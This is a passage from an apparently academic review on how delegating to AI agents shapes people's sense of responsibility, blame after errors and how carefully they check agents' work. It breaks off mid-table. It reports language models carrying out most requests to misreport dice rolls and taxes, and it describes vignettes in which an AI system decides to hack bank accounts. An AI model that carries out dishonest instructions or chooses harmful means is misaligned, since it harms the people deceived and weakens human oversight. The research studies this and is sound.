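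The drop from 95% to 75% is smaller but more puzzling, and the researchers had not expected it. Participants who write rules cannot claim ignorance, because they decide exactly which number the agent will report for every roll. The agent only makes the reports. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the experiments, Zoe Rahwan compares delegation to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting it in person. The comparison fits the rule-writers well, since they knew what the agent would report.

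At the end of their first study, Köbis and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for their choices in the task, how guilty they felt about the bonus, and how much control they had. Later studies also asked about guilt and responsibility. The researchers treated these questions as exploratory and report that they "did not find any clear interpretation" of the answers. So although they measured felt responsibility, they inferred from participants' behavior that delegating made cheating morally easier. The unclear answers are slight evidence against the idea that people felt less responsible as they became less honest. They don't rule it out, because participants answered after making their choices, when anyone who had cheated had a reason to reinterpret how they felt.

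How people behaved depended far more on what they had to put into words than on whether the delegate was a human or a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human go-between and once for an agent based on a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. In a similar experiment on taxes, participants wanted the agent to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

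Using a machine instead of a person had more effect on whether the requests were carried out. Human go-betweens carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. A person who delegates to a colleague can expect some resistance to a bad instruction, but with those models the supervisor was often the only one in a position to refuse.

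Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated their decisions in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People do not always care less about decisions they delegate, and having to settle a policy in advance may even make some of them more careful.

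### When the agent feels like an extension of oneself

All of this assumes that people experience an agent as separate from themselves. An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, proposes that an agent may carry out a person's intentions so reliably that its actions feel like the person's own, much as a practised typist is aware of writing and not of moving fingers. The draft calls this "proxy agency", a term the psychologist Albert Bandura used differently, for getting things done by knowingly relying on others to act on one's behalf.

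The draft's main example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades look like the ones she would have made, so she approves them all. The agent then starts exploiting less-informed traders. She can see these trades, but they seem like her own strategy working well, and it doesn't occur to her to stop them.

The proposed mechanism extends the experiments with hidden cues. If an action feels more like one's own when it is easy to select, a suggestion that matches what a person already wants might feel that way too, even if an agent produced it. The draft calls this match "semantic fluency" and predicts that people's sense of agency will fall steadily as they hand over more to a generic agent. With a personalised agent, it should stay level or rise at first, peak when the agent suggests or drafts actions that the person can still veto, and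 drop only as the agent approaches full autonomy.

Van der Waa and colleagues argued that people must feel responsible for an agent to control it properly. But in the investor's case, a strong feeling of authorship goes together with little checking, because people don't usually audit what they regard as their own decisions. If a designer made supervisors feel that an agent's work was their own, the supervisors might catch fewer errors.

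The draft has no data of its own, however. It proposes an experiment in which people share a limited resource through either a generic or a personalised agent, and specifies which results would count against the theory. The central idea would be wrong if personalisation made no difference to how the sense of agency changes with automation. There would be no shield if people overruled a personalised agent as soon as it began to harm others.

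The support from other work is indirect. The players felt more in control when a computer discarded their mistakes, which shows that people can take credit for what a machine contributes. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, participants moved a robotic hand with a sensor glove, and the researchers suggest that seeing the hand act may have contributed to their sense of agency over the tone it produced. But all of these people were moving something themselves, moment by moment, unlike the investor. As noted above, help that aimed at the final goal weakened the sense of agency, which counts against extending the idea to agents that work alone for an hour and return with a result. People also seem unlikely to keep feeling that an action was their own once it had gone badly wrong, though the draft allows for this by limiting the effect to harms that are not obvious.

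### Choice, another possible cause, or distance

Delegation usually takes away some of the person's choice, adds another possible cause of the outcome and puts distance between the person and the act, all at once. To find out which of these weakens the feeling of responsibility, we need experiments that changed only one of them.

The experiments with Bobby come closest to isolating another possible cause. Participants rated their control lower with Bobby than when they played alone, even though they pressed the same key with the same result, so they were no further from the act, and had if anything more choice. Of the three effects on reported control, this one has the best support, and it is probably real, since it appeared in both experiments and in the earlier studies with robots. The drop was only 5 to 10 points out of 100, so most people evidently still felt largely in control.

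The evidence that choice matters comes from experiments that restricted what people could do without giving the task to anyone else. Pagliari and colleagues describe one in which participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency over humanoid robot actions* cites a related experiment in which people either chose one of four keys or pressed the one that another person or a robot told them to press. Binding was stronger when they chose freely. These results fit the case of a supervisor who can only click "approve", and the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues tests restricted choice in actual oversight. But loss of choice explains little for a supervisor who still decides what to delegate, how, and when to stop.

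Distance is the most important of the three for people who delegate willingly, but it has the least direct evidence. Pagliari and colleagues report that people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The people giving orders had not lost any choice, so something else must have weakened their sense of agency. It could have been distance or the presence of another person who might be considered the cause.

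The participants who wrote rules for the die rolls are a clearer case because they chose every number in advance, so the agent had no discretion that would make it a meaningful separate cause of what was reported. One in four of them cheated, compared with one in 20 of those who reported the rolls themselves. The most likely explanation is distance from the act. It is still unknown whether distance increased cheating by making people feel less responsible, because the results from the questions that could have settled this were unclear.

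## Who takes the blame after a team error

When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, its biggest competitor, Lufthansa, raised ticket prices sharply and blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) treated his statement as an experimentally testable claim about how people judge such cases.

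Researchers have made two opposite predictions about who gets blamed when a person and an AI system make a mistake together. One is that people shift the blame to the system, because many people distrust algorithms and most prefer to attribute their failures to something other than themselves, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. The other is that the person gets more of the blame. People tend to excuse someone who had little choice. An AI system seems to have very little, because other people wrote its instructions and set its limits, so the human is left as the one who could have acted differently.

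### Blaming the system

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read a short story about a driver at a junction in bad visibility as a car with priority approached. The driver's car had a fictional AI assistant that could give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either on or off, and the story ended with or without a crash. Participants then rated separately how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on scales from −100 to 100.

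After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been on than if it had been off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When there was no crash, they gave the driver and assistant about equal credit, and rated the assistant 86 points higher than after a crash. They gave these ratings even though they agreed that the assistant was a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

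Longin and colleagues then gave the crash story to another 194 people, replacing the AI assistant with a mechanical warning system. The system's rating did not rise when it was on, which supports their conclusion that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. However, the driver's rating fell by 17 points when the system was on. Longin and colleagues count this as no effect, but their reported interval for the difference, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. Some of the leniency towards the driver may therefore have nothing to do with AI. The AI assistant also only gave warnings, so the study provides little evidence about people who let an agent act for them.

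Feier and colleagues studied delegation in a 2019 laboratory experiment with 149 people. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another person in the room for about half of the participants and a simple algorithm for the rest. The researchers had set the algorithm to make errors as often as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant got the bonus only if that answer was correct.

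Participants also said whether they would raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this decision for them, and by how much, up to 4 euros either way. They named an amount for each possible case before they knew which one applied. On average, they gave a reward even after a failure, so blame here means a smaller reward.

| | Own answers used | Delegate's answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, human delegate | €0.73 | €0.83 |
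| Failure, algorithm as delegate | €0.85 | €1.30 |
| Success, human delegate | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Success, algorithm as delegate | €2.38 | €2.70 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received about 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own answers. With a human delegate, the difference was 10 cents. Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not test whether the two differed. People who had delegated to the algorithm also received 32 cents more after a success, although that difference wasn't significant. Participants may have approved of using the algorithm, in which case the extra money after a failure would not show that they shifted the blame.

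Two other experiments had people work alongside software, but neither measured blame directly. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, formed 16 groups of three people and three agents. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay enough into a common fund, or its members faced a 90% chance of losing any money they had kept. The agents followed simple rules that based each payment on what the others had paid in the previous round. Participants didn't know which members were agents.

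Afterwards, 12 of the 15 people in the groups that failed believed the humans had contributed more, when the agents had contributed very slightly more. In the successful groups, 16 of 33 people believed this, although the agents there had contributed about 8% more. Domingos and colleagues interpret the failed groups' answers as a bias toward blaming agents for failure. That is plausible, but only five groups failed, and participants were guessing who had contributed more, not judging who deserved blame.

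In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone navigation app and encouraged them to see the app as an intelligent teammate. They then gave each student a randomly assigned rank, either 1st or 68th out of 74. The students rated whether the app had acted deliberately and whether they themselves had felt in control of the game. Neither rating differed significantly between winners and losers. Among the less sociable students, losers saw less intention in the app than winners did, the opposite of what we would expect if losers shifted blame to the app. These students also felt more in control after winning than after losing, as self-serving bias would predict. With so few students, the experiment can't rule out blame-shifting, but it gives the idea little support.

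### An AI teammate compared with a human one

In the four experiments of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people blame an AI partner more than they would blame a human colleague. Participants read about a two-member team that assessed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or "an Artificial Intelligence system", which the story did not describe further. An audit later found the team responsible for an error, but participants never learned which member had made it.

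The team had discriminated against clients in studies 1 and 4, and had lent people more than they could repay in study 3. In study 2, it falsified clients' financial information in the serious version and mixed up file numbers in the minor one. Some participants imagined being on the team, while others judged an employee in the story.

Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two teammates. A score of 0 means they assigned all of it to the other teammate, 50 means an even split, and 100 means they assigned all of it to the person being judged.

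| Study | Participants | Person judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | An employee | 64.59 | 51.42 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| 4, own role | 601 in both versions | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 |
| 4, another's role | | An employee called Jo | 64.10 | 55.08 |

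The human's responsibility score was higher with an AI teammate than with a human one in every comparison. In study 1, however, participants did not take most of the responsibility in either case. They put more than half of it on a human colleague and split it almost evenly with an AI system. The effect was small (a Cohen's d of 0.24), and its p-value rose from 0.036 to 0.058 in a check that accounted for the slider's direction. The effects in the other three studies were larger and much less likely to be due to chance.

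Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to make its own choices. In study 2, participants used six more sliders to judge which teammate could have had more freedom, independence and say in the work. The employee's average score was about 71 with an AI teammate and 53 with a human one.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable. Replacing the human teammate with an AI system raised the employee's perceived autonomy score by 17.62 points. Among participants who had read about the same kind of teammate, each additional point of autonomy was associated with about 0.30 more points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect through perceived autonomy of about 5.3 points, a little under half of the total effect of 12.15 points.

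Even that share depends on an assumption about cause and effect. The researchers did not vary the employee's autonomy, and participants rated it after assigning responsibility. Participants who had already blamed the employee might have justified that answer by rating the employee as more autonomous. Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether participants might take the blame because working with AI threatens their self-worth, or might spare the AI system because it seems to have less of a mind. Neither explained the effect, although participants did think that the AI system had less of a mind.

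The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. In studies 2 to 4, the responsibility score averaged three answers, including one about who should take most of the punishment. A bank can hardly discipline software as it would an employee, so this question probably pushed scores towards the human. The difference was 7.00 points in study 1, which left the question out, and 10.34 points in study 4, which included it and in which people judged themselves in the same story. The gap between the two studies could easily be chance, but a single question about responsibility would have been easier to interpret.

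All four studies used imagined bank scenarios, so participants had no loans to assess and nothing to lose by accepting the blame. The researchers published their data but did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publicly committing to their analyses in advance. The effect appeared in all four studies, but the same team ran them all using almost the same story, so other researchers still need to test it on a different task.

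### When everyone knows who chose what

In Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants knew exactly what each party had done. They read about a person and an AI system whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated how much each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average blame ratings were:

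| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI system does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI system decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI system orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI system asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the human only set a harmless goal, most of the blame went to whichever party had decided to hack. Ratings of causal responsibility followed the same pattern. By their own account, the Matplotlib operator was in a similar position to the person in the second row, because they gave the agent a harmless goal and left it to work out the rest. The ratings suggest that people would blame the agent more than the operator in such a case, but would still blame the operator a good deal.

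The table also supports the idea that people excuse AI systems. In each role, the human got more blame than an AI system that did the same thing. A human who decided to hack got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system. For carrying out an order, the ratings were 87 and 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest, much as Nyilasy and colleagues do, that people see AI systems as less autonomous. But an AI system that also chose its own goal got no more blame than one that chose only the means, so blame does not simply rise with autonomy.

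People's ratings of the human also depended on how the researchers described the technology. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the human had only asked for money, this split lowered the human's blame from 50 to 28, although the human had done the same thing in both versions. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI system's. A supervisor's share of the blame may therefore depend on how many other parties an incident report mentions.

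### Can both predictions be right?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI assistant with one whose assistant was off, and found that the assistant reduced the driver's blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, and found that the AI teammate increased the person's share of the blame. Both findings can be true at once. Suppose the finance manager from earlier sections approves a wrong payment. She might get all the blame if she had prepared it alone, half if a colleague had prepared it, and something in between if her agent had. She would then get less blame with the agent than alone, but more than with a colleague.

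That order is only a hypothesis. The experiment by Feier and colleagues is the best available test, because it included a person's own work, a human delegate and an algorithm. On average, people who delegated to the algorithm were treated more leniently than people who delegated to a person, which is the opposite of the predicted order. This conflicts with the findings of Nyilasy and colleagues, and the choice of comparison can't explain the conflict. The results may differ because participants knew the delegate had produced the wrong answer, whereas the bank story left open who had made the mistake. But the evidence for the extra leniency is weak, so the conflict may not be real.

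Blame probably depends heavily on whether people know who made the error. If nobody knows, people have to guess, and they are likely to suspect a human who had more freedom to act. Carro and Lagnado found that people blame an AI system more when it is clear that the system chose the harmful action. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if an AI system had broad authority to act. A full log of an agent's choices could therefore shift blame away from its supervisor, unless the log also shows that the supervisor approved each one.

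The results also depend on whether people judge themselves or someone else. In study 4, participants rated their own responsibility 8 to 10 points lower than Jo's, as self-serving bias predicts. Having an AI teammate did not significantly change this gap. A supervisor and her employer could therefore both hold her more responsible because her partner was an AI system, and still disagree about how responsible she was.

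The effect of doing a real task is less clear. The strongest results come from imagined situations, while the experiments in which people performed a task were small or measured something other than blame. None of these studies had people work with a modern agent built on a language model. A real supervisor would also have more at stake than a study participant, and might try harder to avoid blame.

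### Accepting blame is not the same as having felt responsible

Nyilasy and colleagues point out that companies already encourage employees to "own the outcome" when they use AI, and suggest that working with AI may reinforce this message. If so, supervisors might check an agent's work more carefully than a colleague's. But participants in the four studies answered only after reading that the team had made an error. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how responsible people feel while there is still work to check, as is the questionnaire in the drone study.

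A slider between two teammates also records only how people divide responsibility, not how much they feel. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything may put the slider at 90 while feeling hardly any responsibility. With separate scales, like those of Carro and Lagnado, both ratings can be low or both high.

Accepting blame can be a sign that someone felt little responsibility earlier. For example, two managers might each have an agent that pays a wrong invoice. One manager compares the invoice with the order but misses the error, while the other clicks "approve" without reading it. The second manager may well blame herself more, because she knows she could have caught the error and didn't try. A researcher who only asked them afterwards how much they blamed themselves would conclude that she was the more responsible supervisor.

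To connect felt responsibility with later blame, researchers would have to ask supervisors how responsible they feel before any error comes to light, record how carefully they check, and ask them to divide the blame afterwards. The closest evidence so far concerns the decision to delegate, and it gives little sign that people consider future blame when making it. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, people who failed after delegating to the algorithm got more lenient treatment than those who failed by themselves. Yet 56% of participants delegated when offered the algorithm and 46% when offered a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of puzzles participants thought they had got wrong did predict whether they delegated.

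## Why people check an agent's work less carefully

The finance manager may expect to take the blame for a wrong payment and still approve the next invoice without reading it. Research on social loafing in human teams offers an explanation. It began with Maximilien Ringelmann, who had men pull on a rope in groups of different sizes and measured the total force. Larger groups fell further short of the sum of their members' individual pulls. Poor coordination explains some of the shortfall, but later experiments showed that people in groups also try less hard.

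In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021) review several explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which the members of a growing group share the burden and each feels less pressure to perform. Another is free riding, which happens when people notice that the task will get done without their full effort. People may also compare themselves with their teammates and slow down if the others seem to be slacking.

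Not all of these explanations apply equally well to agents. An agent doesn't visibly slack, so a supervisor who compares their own effort with the agent's has little reason to work less hard. Responsibility can diffuse to an agent only if the supervisor thinks software can be partly responsible. Free riding can happen without that belief, as long as the agent works well enough that the supervisor's effort seems unnecessary.

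### The collective effort model

In 1993, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams brought these ideas together in the collective effort model. According to the model, people work hard when they expect their effort to improve their performance, expect their performance to affect the outcome, and care about that outcome. Working in a team weakens the link between performance and outcome, because one member's good work may not change what the team achieves.

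For a supervisor, the link from effort to performance depends on whether careful checking finds more errors than a glance would. Careful checking finds more if the finance manager can compare each invoice with the original order, but not if the agent gives her a summary of contracts she has never seen.

A supervisor's performance affects the outcome only if the agent makes an error, the supervisor can correct it, and nobody else would have caught it. In the study by van der Waa and colleagues, the health care professionals who could not overrule the agent could not affect the outcome this way, and they lacked motivation to supervise. The model predicts this even for people who feel fully responsible.

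How responsible a supervisor feels mainly affects how much the outcome matters to her. A bonus or the fear of an audit can also make her care about it. But if checking can't find errors, or there are no errors to find, making her feel more responsible won't give her a good reason to check.

Karau and Williams also identified conditions that make loafing more likely. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) lists four: nobody can easily evaluate the individual's contribution, the task seems to have little value, the co-worker performs well, and the contributions are redundant. Supervising a good agent usually meets at least three of these conditions. A careful approval looks the same as a careless one, the agent is usually right, and the supervisor repeats work the agent has already done.

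### When a check is worth the supervisor's time

A simple formula can illustrate how these links combine. It is not a tested theory, and the numbers come from the invented invoice example. Suppose the manager checks an invoice when

s × p × d × L > c

Here s is the share of the loss that she treats as her own, p is the proportion of invoices that are wrong, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an undetected error, and c is the cost of checking. In the example, p × d × L is 14 euros and c is 6 euros, so she stops checking when s falls below 6/14, or about 0.43.

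She may also stop because the agent gets better.

| Wrong invoices | Expected saving from one check | Lowest s at which she checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14.00 euros | 0.43 |
| 1 in 30 | 9.33 euros | 0.64 |
| 1 in 40 | 7.00 euros | 0.86 |
| 1 in 50 | 5.60 euros | None, even at s = 1 |

If a manager treats half the loss as her own, she will check when one invoice in 20 is wrong, because her half of the 14 euros that a check saves on average is more than the 6 euros it costs. If the error rate falls to one in 40, she stops checking, although she feels as responsible as before. Her employer would still like her to check, since each check saves 7 euros on average and costs 6. At one in 50, the employer would also want her to stop. So when a manager checks less, that is poor evidence that she feels less responsible, unless the error rate has stayed the same. She also has to act on her own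 estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong.

Checking is rarely all or nothing, however. Suppose a glance costs 1 euro of the manager's time and catches 30% of errors. With one wrong invoice in 20, the glance saves the company 6 euros on average, for a net gain of 5 euros, compared with 8 from a careful check. But if she counts only half the loss, she sees a gain of 2 euros from the glance (3 minus 1) and 1 euro from the careful check (7 minus 6), so she glances. Someone who feels partly responsible may therefore open every invoice but catch fewer than half the errors she could have caught, and a record of which invoices she opened would not show that she was checking less carefully.

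### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people loaf when they work with a machine. They asked students to look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long it took.

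One group worked alone, and the other worked after Panda, a robotic arm that had supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects in red. The researchers told this second group to find any defects Panda had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda only moved as if it were photographing the boards, and the researchers had prepared its marks in advance. They divided the pictures into four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last. After exclusions, 42 participants remained.

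The two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how much of each board they searched or how long they spent on it. Both uncovered around 90% of the boards. They took about 19 seconds per picture in the first block and 11 in the last, probably because they got faster with practice. The researchers had expected the people working with Panda to search less, spend less time, and cut back further as they saw how reliable Panda was, but changes in effort over time did not differ significantly between the groups either.

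Yet the people working with Panda found an average of only 3.3 of the five defects it had left unmarked, while people working alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the Panda group kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite a similar experiment with an automated assistant, in which people opened the information that would have exposed an error, missed the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been.

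In a questionnaire at the end, both groups agreed they had felt responsible for the task, and their ratings did not differ significantly. People can therefore catch fewer errors without saying they feel less responsible. But this evidence comes from one question, which participants answered after 90 minutes of work, and the study was only large enough to detect big differences between groups.

The difference in defects found is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the result needs repeating with more people.

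Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with motivation. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people who rarely find a target tend to miss the few that appear. The group with Panda had encountered no unmarked defects in the first 240 pictures. By then, the group working alone had found dozens of defects without help, so its members had more practice and more reason to expect another.

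The loss was also small compared with what the Panda robot contributed. Assuming participants removed none of Panda's correct marks, they and the robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last block, while people working alone found about 19 per block. The participants working with Panda still contributed less than they could have.

### When the second inspector sees the first one's work

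In Cymek's 2024 experiments, a human partner replaced the robot. Participants searched for the letter E in noisy images that resembled mammograms and ignored the letter F. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone, and about 40 believed they were one of two inspectors examining the same images one after the other.

In the first experiment, Cymek told inspectors that only their team's combined performance would count. Each inspector had a partner doing the same work but could not see what the partner had marked. Inspectors searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone and found at least as many targets, even though these conditions should have encouraged loafing. They also strongly disagreed with the statement that they had sometimes relied on their partner so that they could rest. On average, two inspectors together found 6.4 of the nine targets in each block, compared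 with 3.6 for one person alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and spent significantly less time searching. They still found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, so the shorter search may have been a sensible response to the marks rather than a lapse in motivation.

Seeing a partner's results therefore made people search less in these experiments, but sharing the task alone did not. Diffusion of responsibility is a weak explanation for this difference, because participants shared the task in both cases. The collective effort model is a better one, since the second inspector can see from a marked image that much of the work may already be done. With only about 20 people in each role, though, Cymek could have missed a modest amount of loafing in the first experiment.

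Agents usually show their results to the supervisor, so the second experiment is more like supervision. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked far fewer chemicals themselves. They didn't put the saved effort into another task for which they alone were responsible, which looks more like loafing than a good use of time. Even so, the pairs found more defects than people working alone.

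Stieglitz and colleagues had 102 people do a work-related task online with help from a text-based virtual assistant, and compared their loafing during the task to their general tendency to loaf. The results indicated loafing, and participants also tended to cede responsibility to the assistant. In the circuit-board study, by contrast, people who worked with Panda still felt responsible for the task. People may find it easier to hand responsibility to something that talks to them than to a robotic arm that marks pictures. But finding both loafing and ceded responsibility doesn't establish that one caused the other, because a helpful assistant could have produced both.

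### Trust, complacency and fading attention

A supervisor who checks less may simply have learned that the agent is good. By the end of the third block, participants in the circuit-board study had seen Panda mark 72 defects and had found none that it missed. If Panda had been missing 4% of defects, it would have had only about a 5% chance of marking 72 in a row without a miss. Participants therefore had good reason to think it missed very few, and they couldn't have known that it would miss five of the next 24. Supervisors whose trust is justified can still miss errors when an agent's performance suddenly changes.

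People adjust their effort to how well a partner performs. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. In another study, researchers told some inspectors that their partner was highly experienced, although the partner found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors found as many flaws as inspectors who were told nothing about the partner's experience. They apparently paid more attention to the partner's mistakes than to the description.

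Complacency is a reduction in checking that goes beyond what the agent's record justifies. Tkiouat (2024), in *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation*, describes a well-known account by the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Monitoring that catches nothing feels like wasted effort, so each time the automation works properly, the person monitoring it becomes a little more careless. Only a failure with noticeable consequences reverses this. A supervisor who skips checks can also go on believing that the agent makes no errors, because she doesn't see the ones she has let through.

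Attention also fades with time, whatever a person thinks of the machine. Tkiouat cites adaptive gain theory, which holds that people are unlikely to focus on one task for long before they start looking for something else to attend to. Even someone with sole responsibility for monitoring a machine would face this problem.

Tkiouat tested a way to keep drivers attentive in an automated car. In a simulator, the car sometimes prompted 30 participants to monitor the road. For one group, these requests lasted 30 seconds and ended with the driver taking control. For the other, they lasted two minutes and the driver only watched. The first group stayed more engaged, looked at the road more, and took control faster when the car later prompted everyone to do so.

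Participants could lose points, and therefore part of their pay, for accidents and traffic violations whether they or the car was driving. Both groups had the same financial stake in how the car drove, but their attention still differed. This is good evidence that attention can drop even when a person has just as much to lose. It doesn't show why attention dropped, because the groups differed both in how long they watched and in whether they then had to act. Long requests to monitor could have tired people, or taught them that they would never have to act afterwards.

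Loafing, justified trust, complacency and fading attention can all lead a manager to leave an invoice unread, but they call for different responses. If she loafs because she doesn't bear the loss, giving her more responsibility could help. If she trusts the agent for good reasons, her employer may want to let her check less. A complacent manager needs to find out about errors she has missed, and one whose attention fades after an hour needs shorter sessions or something to do.

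### Does feeling responsible lead people to act?

Studies of drivers come close to testing why people check an agent's work less carefully. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (Titah, 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review) describes two studies of what leads people to take back control of a self-driving car. In the first, drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to keep track of what was happening around them. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when using an automated car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control if something went wrong.

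If the sense of agency is a clue to felt responsibility, as researchers often assume, this result counts against the idea that people act because they feel responsible. Titah goes further and concludes that a sizeable proportion of users may feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene. The result doesn't establish that, because the sense of agency and the intention to take control would be just as unrelated if every driver firmly intended to take control in an emergency. It is also weaker evidence about felt responsibility than about the feeling of control.

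Intention is also a problematic measure because asking drivers whether they would take control if something went wrong assumes that they would notice the problem, and noticing it is much of the difficulty in supervision. The finance manager may sincerely intend to stop every wrong payment, but if she doesn't compare the invoices with the orders, she won't know which payments to stop.

Drivers' intentions to take over from an automated car vary with what they think of the technology. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, a survey of 277 drivers, found that trust in the safety of automated cars was important in whether drivers intended to take over. In scenarios about road and weather conditions, drivers who found automated driving more useful and easier to use were less inclined to take over. The survey asked drivers when they think they would step in, so it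 doesn't show whether they would see the danger in time.

In Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, lead researcher George Nasser says drivers in an Australian study rated their awareness of the situation higher when the car was automated than when they drove themselves. But with automation they recognised hazards less well and travelled further before reacting. This was true of hazards they could have anticipated, such as a car with its indicators on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

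Tkiouat, whose thesis Titah co-supervised, analysed what 1,665 drivers in Quebec said about their habits, which is less hypothetical than asking about their intentions. Their cars could both steer within a lane and adjust their speed. Trust had a correlation of 0.49 with using automation in uncertain conditions near the limits of what the system could handle, but only 0.13 with using it when the driver was not alert. Drivers who trusted the system more also rated their own awareness higher (a correlation of 0.39), whereas Titah reported that trust went with less awareness. Given the results from Macquarie, the high self-ratings may partly be overconfidence.

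Conversely, how risky a situation seems could affect how responsible people feel. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that operators of automated cars keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. In the checking formula, s would then fall along with the supervisor's estimate of p, so a very reliable agent would weaken the motivation to check in two ways. A correlation between responsibility and checking could also arise simply because both depend on how likely an error seems. Suryana's word "only" is probably too strong, because the students who worked with Panda still said they felt responsible after three blocks without a miss.

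## What studies of people supervising AI agents have found

A company can change how its managers think of an agent just by giving it a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent an "AI employee". The paper's invented example, Heath Ledger, does much the same work as the finance manager's agent. It matches invoices to orders and drafts approval memos, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves the company. It also has a job description and a monthly performance review.

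Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. When the researchers asked one manager whose fault it is if the AI makes a mistake, the manager said "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Managers who think this way may see less reason to check an AI employee's work than to check the output of a tool they used themselves.

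### One set of errors, three supposed authors

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues gave the managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budgets. Only the introduction varied, attributing the drafts to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

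Of the 857 managers who took part, 813 passed an attention check, and the researchers could score the accuracy of 713. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. Managers could also ask for a further review. Those who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

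The table gives the effect of the AI employee label compared with the AI tool label, in percentage points.

| | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
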